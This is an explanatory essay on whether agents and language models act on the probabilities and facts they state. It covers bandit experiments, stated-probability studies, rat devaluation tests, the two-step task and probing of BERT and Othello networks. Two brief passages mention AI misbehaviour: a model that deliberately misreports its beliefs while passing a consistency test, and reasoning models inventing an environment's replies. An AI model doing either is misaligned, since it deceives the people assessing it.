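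### Correct reasoning, wrong button

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, which makes it easier to see what information they had when they chose. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* to study what they call the knowing-doing gap. They gave Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, a game in which it repeatedly pressed one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. A good player balances pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

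One standard method scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them, in 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the correct button.

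The model's reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pressed the button with the highest score only 21 per cent of the time, and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time (64 per cent in the paper's introduction). This is unusually good evidence that the model did not apply what it knew, since it had just written down the answer and its instructions were to act on it.

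When the researchers made sure every button was tried at the start, the same model did almost as well as the standard method. It could choose sensibly among buttons it had tried, but it avoided untried ones even when it had calculated that they were better choices.

Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on reasoning the models had written themselves. The training reinforced the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards. Both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons the smaller model tried from 50 to 70 per cent. At noughts and crosses against a random opponent, training raised the smaller model's average result from 0.15 to 0.75.

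The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained the smaller ones. The smaller models could have played better because they reasoned better or because they acted on their reasoning more often.

### Abilities that fade in a larger task

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) compared what models could do when a step was a small task of its own with what they did when it was part of a larger task. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. For an 8-centimetre block, a single measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of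 16 measurements by 0.2.

The researchers also asked each model to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors on that task to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully when building. The model's score is its actual improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement in the simulation. For example, if random choice gives 15 centimetres, the simulation gives 18 and the model builds 17, its score is 2/3.

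Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. The larger task's longer text did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its measuring ability allowed.

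It is hard to call this unapplied knowledge, for two reasons. A model could be good at each step but bad at combining them, although the researchers found from the logs that models nearly always had the right approach. A model may also have a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained it to keep its output short and finish promptly, and a model that gives up some height to save time could be applying everything it knows. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out those that reason at length before answering, because those models often invented the environment's replies.

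### Stated probabilities and bets in newer models

More recent work asks models for a probability and a decision about the same case. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss from a bad decision into the loss the model would have incurred by acting correctly on its stated probability, and the amount its actual decision adds to or subtracts from that loss. The dice game with an $8 prize illustrates this split.

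| Player | Stated chance of a 1 | Bet | Loss from the stated chance | Loss from departing from it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old habit | 1/10 | A | $0 | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| Mistaken about the die | 1/6 | A | $2.20 | $0 | $2.20 |
| States the wrong chance, bets well | 1/6 | B | $2.20 | −$2.20 | $0 |

A player who bets from old habit and a player who bets from a mistaken belief make the same bet and have the same total loss, but we can tell them apart by the chance each one states. The negative entry is for a player who bets better than the stated chance implies, which suggests that the bet was based on something other than that chance.

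Sun and colleagues showed models a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. Separately, they asked the models to decide whether to predict the outcome, given the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. If the penalty is 7 for a false alarm and 3 for a miss, a model should predict the outcome only if its probability is above 0.7. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 made no errors when it reasoned at medium effort. With reasoning off, its decisions departed from its stated probabilities, which added substantially to its penalties.

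They then gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked it only to choose. With medium reasoning, it reliably made the right choice. Without reasoning, its choice agreed with the probability in 87.0 to 89.9 per cent of cases. In the other 10 to 13 per cent, it chose wrongly despite having both the probability and the costs. This is close to the player's situation, though the cause is more likely to be trouble with the calculation than an old habit.

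If, with reasoning, the model can apply a probability it is given, then a mismatch between its separate answers probably means that it used a different estimate to make its decision. It would then be wrong to say that the model knew the stated figure and ignored it.

Training can also improve stated probabilities and decisions separately. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in several ways. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but decisions the model made separately improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. When the model had to state a probability before deciding, much of the benefit of decision training disappeared. The researchers suggest that it had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision. They found a broadly similar pattern in a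 Llama model of similar size.

A model's decisions sometimes contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for probabilities and diagnoses in four medical tasks. If a stated probability reflects all the information the model has, then among patients given the same probability, such as a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, those the model diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the rest. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried extra information about who was ill.

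For the stronger models, the decision usually added little information to the stated probability. Including it reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Rounding could account for some of this, since a model might state 30 per cent for patients it treats slightly differently. Yamin and colleagues caution that a model that passed would behave like someone who holds the stated belief, but a model that deliberately misreported its belief could also pass.

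The strongest evidence that models' stated probabilities are consistent with their actions comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's answers and tested whether it could predict the others.

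For the most capable models, a single stated probability predicted choices with high accuracy, giving over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. GPT-5.6 Terra also came closest to switching where its instructions said it should. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the same decision was presented as a bet, which would mislead an observer who computed their beliefs from those bets. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise found that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success, with some aversion to risk.

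Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Comparing a probability and a decision from separate runs therefore requires care, because a model can state 0.3 in one run and act on 0.5 in another without failing to apply what it knows.

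### Whether an unused figure is a belief

Suppose a model always gives the right probability when asked, but the figure never affects what it does. One answer is that this is not a belief. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein argue that one should attribute a belief only under conditions such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that a single verbal report is not enough. Smolin and Wilder use a version of the view that belief is whatever makes the most sense of behaviour, and a figure that predicts no action does not help to make sense of behaviour. The figure is like the number on the machine's counter, which can be correct even though every bet comes from the printed list.

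The other answer is that a belief doesn't have to guide every action it bears on. People often know better than they act, which would be impossible if it did. Stating a figure is also an action. The player with the old habit uses the chance of 1/10 to answer questions, choose the urn and advise a friend, and would be surprised to see a 1 on half of the rolls. It would be odd to say that this player doesn't believe the chance is 1/10 just because one kind of bet doesn't reflect it.

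The second answer is convincing for the player because the figure affects so much else. It is much less convincing when a figure appears only in reply to a direct question and does not affect the agent's other answers, advice or plans. In the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, the stated figure predicts a wide range of decisions, so it is unlikely to be isolated in this way. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Qwen3-8B is a harder case for anyone who takes stated figures as beliefs, because decision training improved its decisions but hardly changed the probabilities it gave.

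## Testing use from outside by changing odds, prizes and goals

When an agent states one probability and its choices imply another, an observer who cannot look inside the agent can still change the game and see whether its choices change accordingly. In kosti's dice game, the observer can change the prizes, the die, or what the player is betting on.

### Changing the prize

Suppose a player takes bet B whenever it pays $10 or more. If bet A pays $50, switching at $10 implies a probability of 10/60, or 1/6. If A pays $100 and the player still switches at $10, the implied probability is 10/110, or 1/11. If A pays $25, it is 10/35, or 2/7. The die is the same in all three cases, so the observer can conclude that the player isn't maximising expected winnings with a fixed estimate.

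The player with the one-fifth rule passes this test, switching at $20 when A pays $100 and at $5 when A pays $25. Both switching points imply a probability of 1/6. The mistaken player, the risk-lover and the player who overweights small chances also pass, because their switching points rise in proportion to A's prize too. Finding the same implied probability at both prizes therefore excludes little beyond rules that ignore A's prize.

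An agent can fail the prize test, giving an answer that changes with the prize, and still be acting on a probability. One of the machines described earlier stores an estimate p and switches at 1/p dollars. With p = 0.1 it switches at $10 whatever A pays, so it produces the same 1/6, 1/11 and 2/7 as the player who always switches at $10, even though it uses its estimate. Failing the test does count against goal-serving use.

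### Changing the die and saying so

The observer now replaces the ten-sided die with a twenty-sided one and tells the player before the next bet. The chance of a 1 falls to 1/20, so the right switching point falls from $5.56 to 50/19, or $2.63.

| Player | Switch with ten sides | Switch with twenty sides | Implied probability with twenty sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken about the die | $10.00 | $2.63 | 0.050 |
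| Risk-lover | $10.00 | $5.78 | 0.104 |
| Overweights small chances | $10.90 | $6.49 | 0.115 |
| One-fifth rule | $10.00 | $10.00 | 0.167 |
| Old habit | $10.00 | $10.00 | 0.167 |
| Machine that switches at 1/p | $10.00 | $20.00 | 0.286 |

The first row holds if the mistaken player had miscounted the sides and now believes the announcement. The risk-lover switches where (50/y)^1.365 = 19. The player who overweights small chances weights a chance of 0.05 as 0.132 and a chance of 0.95 as 0.793.

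The direction in which the switching point moves is more informative than where it ends up. The risk-lover's implied probability is still about twice the true one, but the switching point has fallen, as the goal requires. An observer might have taken the number in the one-fifth rule for the player's estimate of the odds, but the announcement doesn't change that number. The 1/p machine's switching point moves a lot after the announcement, but in the wrong direction.

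The player with the old habit fails the test despite knowing the probability of a 1 both before and after the change. A failure therefore shows only that this bet doesn't depend on that probability.

A player can also pass the test without using the probability. Some players might become wary whenever the dealer changes anything, and demand less from bet B for that reason alone. The observer can check for this by announcing a new ten-sided die of a different colour, which should not move the switching point. A player might also have memorised one switching point for ten-sided dice and another for twenty-sided dice. To test for this, the observer can use dice with 7, 13 and 33 sides, for which the player should switch at $8.33, $4.17 and $1.56. Each unusual die that the player handles correctly makes a memorised list less likely, but never rules one out.

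### A new bet on the same die

The observer can also keep the same die and change the goal. Suppose the player wins $50 for correctly guessing whether at least one 1 will appear in a given number of rolls. The observer starts with one roll and adds more until the player guesses yes.

Someone who puts the chance of a 1 at 1/6 says yes from four rolls onwards, because the chance of at least one 1 in four rolls is then 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 0.52. Someone who puts it at 1/10 switches to yes at seven rolls, and someone who puts it at 1/20 switches at fourteen. A correct guess pays the same either way, so attitudes to risk make no difference. With the ten-sided die, the mistaken player switches to yes at four rolls and the risk-lover at seven, although both switched at $10 in the original game.

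The old habit doesn't cover this game, so the player who has it also changes at seven rolls, and at fourteen after the announcement. The one-fifth rule only compares two prizes, so it doesn't apply here.

If one announcement shifts a player's choices in both games by the right amounts, the simplest explanation is that both sets of choices depend on the same estimate. Two separate rules that each respond to the number of sides would give the same results, but the player would need another rule for every new game the observer invents.

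### Why the observer must look before the agent relearns

An agent that never consults a probability will often come to make the right choice after a change if it has enough time. The learner described earlier, for example, keeps a running value for each bet and moves it 1 per cent of the way towards each result. The prize for bet B is now fixed at $4. With the ten-sided die, the stored values settle near $5 for A and $3.60 for B, so the learner picks A.

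With the twenty-sided die, A is worth $2.50 a roll and B $3.80. The learner still picks A at first, because its stored values reflect the old die. As it loses more often, its stored value for A falls. If wins came at exactly the expected rate, that value would drop below $3.60 after about 80 rolls, and the learner would switch to B.

A player who works out the new odds from the announcement picks B on the first roll. After several hundred rolls, a player who learns only from results would probably be choosing B too. An observer can therefore tell them apart by their first choice after the change, or by any choice they make while the observer withholds the results.

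### Agents that nobody can tell

Some agents can't be told that the odds have changed. The agents that Richens and colleagues consider receive a goal and a history of states and actions, but not the odds, which the theorem assumes never change.

If someone replaces the worn button with one that works half the time, the robot with the stored threshold will still switch at 5. A robot that calculates from an estimate of 0.1, fixed when its training ended, will do the same. The second robot uses its estimate every time, but nobody outside can update that estimate, so the robot's failure to adapt is no evidence that it doesn't use one.

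The observer could show the robot an invented history in which the pump started on half the presses. A robot that learns from its history would then bet differently. But the theorem doesn't require a robot to do so, because an agent that already knows the fixed odds has nothing to learn from past presses. The theorem's procedure varies only the goals, and both a planner and a long enough list of thresholds can pass every such test.

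A language model is easier to test. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, but the prompt can contain the new odds.

An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt is about agents that do receive announcements of changes to their environment. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* describes the agent as a function that takes an announced change and returns a policy for the changed environment. The agent must do nearly as well as possible after every change in a broad class. The observer announces a mixture of two changes, with probabilities q and 1 − q, and finds the q at which the agent's decision flips.

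In the dice game, the dealer could announce that the die has ten sides with probability q and twenty sides otherwise, while bet B pays $4. The chance of rolling a 1 is then 0.05 + 0.05q. Bet A becomes the better choice when this chance exceeds 4/54, which happens when q is above about 0.48. By observing many such switches between bets, an observer can work out how the factors that affect the agent's success influence one another.

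The post's author argues that even this doesn't reveal a world model that the agent uses in its thinking, because the proof reconstructs a model from behaviour, using variables the observer chose. The author also objects that real agents learn of changes through their senses, not from announcements. One of the theorem's authors agreed in a comment that announcements are unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so the theorem also covers agents that can do so. That answers the objection about announcements, but doesn't show that the agent uses the reconstructed model in its thinking.

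### Spoiled food and free water

Experimenters can let a rat learn, away from the lever, that a prize has lost its value. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, which in one experiment was sucrose pellets. One group later ate some pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. When these rats could press the lever again, they pressed less than rats that had received the pellets and the injection at separate times.

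During this last stage, the lever produced no pellets, so the rats could not learn directly, by pressing and tasting a pellet, that pressing was no longer worthwhile. A rat that relied on a cached value for pressing would have pressed as much as the others, because that value would still reflect the time when pellets were good. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers that produce different flavours of pellet. The experimenter devalues only one flavour. A rat that connects each lever with its own food will then prefer the lever for the other flavour, whereas a rat that had only lost its appetite would press both levers less. They also report that, under some conditions, animals with extensive training keep working for food they no longer want. The same animal can therefore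 pass the test early in training and later behave like the player with the old habit.

Devaluation resembles changing the prize in the dice game. To pass the test, a rat must connect the lever with the pellet, but it doesn't need to estimate how often a press delivers one. It may not need to plan step by step either. An agent could store, for each action, how often it expects to reach each later state, and multiply those figures by the states' current values. Neuroscientists call such a store a *successor representation*, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that values calculated this way respond to devaluation. But if a door closed halfway along a familiar route, the stored figures would still describe the open route until the agent relearned them.

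Lynn Hammond changed the odds instead, in an experiment published in 1980. Thirsty rats had learned to press a lever for water. Hammond then supplied water just as often when they did not press, and their pressing declined. A press was as likely as before to bring water, but it no longer made water any more likely. The relevant quantity is the difference

P(water given a press) − P(water given no press),

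which had fallen to zero. Psychologists call this change *contingency degradation*.

Contingency degradation tests sensitivity to the odds more directly than devaluation does, but relearning is harder to rule out. The rats could discover the change only by receiving the free water. A learner with one cached value for pressing and another for waiting would also press less, because the free water would raise the value of waiting.

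### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues devised a game in which values change slightly all the time and each choice acts as a test. A player first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent. Right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options that may pay money, and their chances of paying drift slowly throughout the game.

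Suppose a player chooses left, happens to land on the blue screen, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits left and becomes more likely to choose it again. A player who uses the transition probabilities reasons that blue now looks better and that right is the usual way to reach it.

For example, if both screens seemed worth 0.5 before and the win raises blue to 0.6, left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53. Right is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, so the win makes this player more likely to switch. After a win on the green screen, both kinds of player would be more likely to stay with left.

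The 17 participants each played about 200 rounds. As a group, they tended to repeat choices that had led to a win, but this tendency depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common or the rare route. Under a purely model-free account of this kind, the route would make no difference. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies, the median weight was 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. Participants varied considerably, and the route influenced choices in the model-based direction for only 10 of the 17.

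A player who knew only that right "usually" leads to the blue screen would switch in the same circumstances, because any estimate above one half makes going right the better way to get there. The pattern therefore does not show that any player had 70 per cent in mind.

The modest weight on planning is also hard to interpret. Planning barely helps in this game, so even a participant who understood the odds perfectly would have had little reason to use them. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning brought no improvement. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random.

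### A list with four entries that looks like planning

Akam and colleagues raise the stronger objection in the same paper. They studied a simpler version of the game in which planning does help. The common route has a probability of 80 per cent, and each screen offers a single option. One screen gives a prize 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these odds swap every 50 trials. A player could do well by following a short list of rules.

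| Screen on the last trial | After a win | After no win |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Choose left | Choose right |
| Blue | Choose right | Choose left |

Someone following the list who chose left, reached blue by the rare route and won will choose right next, as a planner would. The list never changes, and using it requires no prediction about where left or right will lead. Model-free learning can produce the list if the learner treats the last trial's screen and result as part of its current situation. In the simulations, agents using this strategy won more often than the standard model-free learners.

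An observer can distinguish this player from a planner by checking whether earlier trials affect its choices, since the list depends only on the last trial and a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones. But a more sophisticated player could gather evidence over many trials about which screen is currently better and always choose the option assigned to that screen. It would not use the transition probabilities to choose between left and right, yet its choices closely resembled a planner's and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both strategies to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but a human participant usually completes about 200.

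The usual analysis also had a flaw. In the simpler game, it made even the basic model-free learner appear to respond to the route. The learner tended to have a stronger preference on trials when it chose correctly, so it was more likely to repeat those choices. Correct choices also led more often to a win by the common route or a loss by the rare one, so this repetition looked like a response to the route. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the false signal.

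Akam and colleagues doubt that such lists explain most results from people, who learn the structure of the game from the instructions and play it only briefly. The concern is greater for animals because they train for much longer. One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that left begins to lead mostly to blue. A player who follows the four-entry list will then choose the wrong option, but one who tracks the transitions can adjust.

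Later researchers adopted this remedy. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used occasional reversals to block such lists. Because rewards and transitions changed independently, the researchers could also separate brain activity that predicted the next state from activity that predicted reward. They attribute prediction of the next state to the anterior cingulate cortex. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, simulated players received an explicit signal at each reversal, so the game closely resembles the announced change of die.

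### Devaluation for learning machines

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) adapted this kind of test to artificial agents. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". In their simplest version, an agent moves around a grid with an exit at each end. The first exit gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 2, so the agent learns to head for the first exit from almost everywhere.

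The researchers then cut the first exit's reward to 1. They start the agent right beside that exit, behind a one-way passage, so it learns about the lower reward without seeing the rest of the grid again. Then they put it back in the middle. A planner with a good model immediately heads for the second exit. A simple learner with cached values has updated only the values close to the first exit, so from the middle it still heads for the first exit.

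The score is the total number of extra training steps an agent needs before it reliably reaches the second exit. It is called a regret in the paper, but it is not the regret in the theorem. An agent that learned a model and fully recalculated its plan scored 0, even when it learned slowly. A standard model-free learner scored about 14,900.

The researchers also tested MuZero, a model-based system that had set records on Atari games. The task was to drive an underpowered car up or down a hill, again with two possible end points. At its best setting, MuZero scored about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for a model-free learner. It had carried over some useful learning but still fell well short of an ideal planner.

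Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argue that the amount of later training is a poor measure, because most learning methods, with or without a model, will eventually find the second exit once the agent can explore the whole grid again. They therefore test only whether the agent changes its route while its new experience is still confined to the area around the first exit.

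They also show that an agent can fail this test even if it has and uses a model. They compared three simple agents that learned models of the same grid and did about equally well before the change, but only one changed its route afterward. Another updated the value of a square only when it was standing there, so the change never affected its values for squares away from the first exit. The third predicted two steps ahead, assuming it would keep behaving as it had in training. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two larger systems that learn models from images, also adapted poorly.

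These experiments change a reward but not the transition probabilities, so they correspond to changing the prize in the dice game. Passing shows that an agent can combine a new reward with what it knows about routes, but not that it would respond to new odds.

### Current agents when the facts change

Many recent tests change how the environment works without telling the agent. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), Wang, Lai and colleagues asked eight language models to make decisions in settings such as healthcare and finance. Each case lists several measurements, and a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best. Partway through, one relevant measurement stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction. The models can try out invented cases at any time to learn the rule.

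On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67. GPT-6 Sol scored 62, and the weakest model scored 8. When the researchers left the rule unchanged, scores rose by about 6 points on average, and by almost 15 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, so its main difficulty seems to be finding the rule in the first place.

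Wang and colleagues also asked each model which measurements mattered before and after the change. The four highest scorers ranked in the same order on how accurately they identified what had changed. We would expect this if models act on the rules they report, but the comparison is between different models, and a generally more capable one might do better at both for separate reasons. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that never detected the change had no new fact to use.

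*EvoBelief* (2026) describes a similar unannounced change in a small grid game. A blue key opens a locked door for 20 rounds, after which only a green key works. A red key that matches the door never opens it. The EvoBelief system, which runs experiments and revises its rules, solved most rounds before and after the change. A comparison system with a frozen world model, which corresponds to the robot whose estimate nobody can update, rarely solved the two harder types of level. The change of key may not explain all its failures, because those levels also had hidden requirements, such as a box that could be lifted only with the door shut.

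Other researchers give the agent a written description of how the environment has changed. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) contrasts two ways of using that description. A model-free agent learns to map the text directly to actions. The paper's alternative uses the text to predict what will happen and trains a policy on those predictions, with the aim of handling descriptions the agent has never seen.

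In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to announce a change by making the same changes with and without an announcement. They gave seven language models tasks to complete by typing commands on a computer, and altered something that a successful solution had relied on. For instance, a folder the agent would normally write to might become read-only. The task could still be solved, but not in the original way.

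On the largest set, with 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent when the models had to discover the change themselves. Stating the change in the instructions recovered 71.7 per cent of the loss on average, ranging from 59 to 82 per cent across models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to find and understand the change. The rest may reflect facts that the models knew and did not apply, but some altered tasks may also have required more work.

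The models also differed in how they responded to changes they had noticed. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of runs on this set, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 per cent of all runs and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. The comparison may favour GPT-5.5, because it designed the changes and judged the transcripts, and the researchers kept only tasks that it could solve at least once.

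Most of these changes concern facts that either hold or don't, such as whether a folder accepts new files. A model can respond correctly to them without any graded estimate of a probability. To test for such an estimate, the researchers could announce that a command now fails on three attempts in ten instead of one in ten, and vary how long a slower but more reliable alternative takes. The delay at which the model changes command would be a switching point, and the announcement should move it by an amount the observer can calculate in advance.

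Singh and colleagues also found that training can make an agent better at familiar tasks without making it much better at handling changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on the original tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on the altered ones. After training that included both original and altered versions of the same tasks, the model succeeded on 59.8 per cent of the original test tasks and 29.5 per cent of the altered ones.

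## Testing use from inside the network

Nobody can tell the robot at the control panel that someone has replaced its button, but an observer with access to the robot's internal activity could change its estimate directly and see whether its bets change too. This is easy if the estimate is a labelled number in the robot's memory. In a neural network, the internal activity is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so the observer has to find the estimate first.

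### Moving the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3

Suppose a network controls the robot and has learned to use many buttons, each of which starts the pump on between 2 and 50 per cent of presses. When the network bets on 50 presses of a button, the observer wants to know whether it uses an estimate of the chance that a press will start the pump.

1. Find a quantity that tracks the chance. The observer records the network's activity with many buttons and trains a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that reads a quantity from internal activity. The probe should also give the right chance for buttons left out of its training.
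2. Check that the probe isn't doing the work. If the activity contains a record of past presses and starts, a powerful probe could divide one by the other and produce an estimate that the network never makes. The observer therefore trains the same kind of probe on an untrained network, or on the robot's raw inputs. If it does as well there, its success shows nothing about what the network has learned.
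3. Remove the quantity. A network that uses it should stop treating different buttons differently. If it now treats every button as having a chance of 0.25, for example, it will switch at 12 whichever button it faces.
4. Set the quantity to a new value, leave everything else alone, and predict the new choice.

For a worn button with a chance of 0.1, the last step gives these predictions.

| Estimate set to | Predicted switching point | Implied probability |
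|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 0.29 |

The button still works on only one press in ten, so a successful edit makes the robot's bets worse. With its estimate at 0.3, the robot will bet on "more than 14 starts", though the true chance of that is less than one in 10,000.

The intermediate edits help rule out cruder explanations. A network with one rule for worn buttons and another for new ones might jump straight from a switching point of 5 to one of 25. Very small edits should not change the switching point, because 5 remains correct for any estimate up to about 0.113.

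The observer should also try the same edit when the robot has a different goal, such as guessing whether the pump will start at least once in a given number of presses. The robot should first guess yes at seven presses if its estimate is 0.1, and at two presses if its estimate is 0.3.

### When the prediction fails

If the switch stays at 5 after an edit to 0.3, the robot's bets may not depend on the edited state. The machine with the printed list and the counter would pass the first two steps and then fail in this way. But the switch could also stay at 5 because the network holds a second copy of the estimate or recalculates it later. Reading the estimate again at a later stage would show whether it was still 0.3.

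If the switch moves in the wrong direction, the robot uses the state but not in a way that serves its goal. For example, a robot that switches at 0.5/p would move its switch from 5 to 2 when its estimate of p rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

The switching point may also move in the right direction by the wrong amount. For the robot that counts every press twice, it would move from 10 to 30. For the robot that believes the chance is 0.2 but counts only 25 of the 50 presses, it would move from 5 to 10 if the observer doubled the robot's estimate to 0.4. In each case, dividing the switching point by the estimate gives the number of presses the robot counts. The observer can therefore separate the robot's belief from its decision rule, which it could not do from the bets alone.

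We learn less from an edit that disrupts the robot's behavior in general. If the robot starts raising its arms at random, or fails at tasks unrelated to buttons, the edit has probably damaged the network. A random edit of the same size can show how much damage to expect from any edit that large.

The switch could move upwards, as expected, merely because the edit made the robot more likely to raise its right arm, which signals "more than k". The observer can check for this by swapping the two signals. A higher estimate should still move the switch up, but a preference for the right arm would now move it down.

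### Information that a network carries but does not use

Many researchers once took an accurate probe as a sign that a network used the information the probe could read. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing that information. They cite Ravichander and colleagues (2020), who had found that networks encode grammatical properties even when a task doesn't require them.

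They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. To remove a property such as part of speech, they first trained a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict the property from the model's activity. They then deleted the directions the probe relied on and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

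The table gives percentages for four of the six properties they tested, measured at BERT's last layer when the words were visible to it.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest answer | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
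| Part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across all six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing the property.

The row for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Removing them meant deleting 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much harm, so we can learn little about grammar from most of the drop in accuracy. The result for part of speech is more informative, because removing it left accuracy at 12.3 per cent, while removing random directions left it at 56.5. Elazar and colleagues also restored the removed information and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 per cent for part of speech but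 only to 73.8 for grammatical relations, so they had deleted more than they intended when removing grammatical relations.

They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. The result also depends on the task. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 for random removal. This small difference suggests that BERT makes some use of the information. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so BERT could still have used the same information in another form.

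### The board inside an Othello network

Removing a state can show that it matters, but researchers test what it does by setting it to a chosen value. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without giving it the board or the rules.

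The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained network. The error rate was still 0.02 per cent when the training data excluded every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, so the model had not simply memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network, so the probe was not computing the board by itself.

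To test whether the model used its representation of the board, researchers adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe read one square as a different colour. The model's predictions changed to match the moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this result as confirmation that the board representation has a causal role.

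Linear probes had done badly in these experiments, with error rates above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and those roles swap after every turn. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked well, and simple additions to the activity were enough to control the model's moves. A simple probe for the button's chance could similarly miss it if the network stores the odds, or the expected number of starts in 50 presses, instead of the probability.

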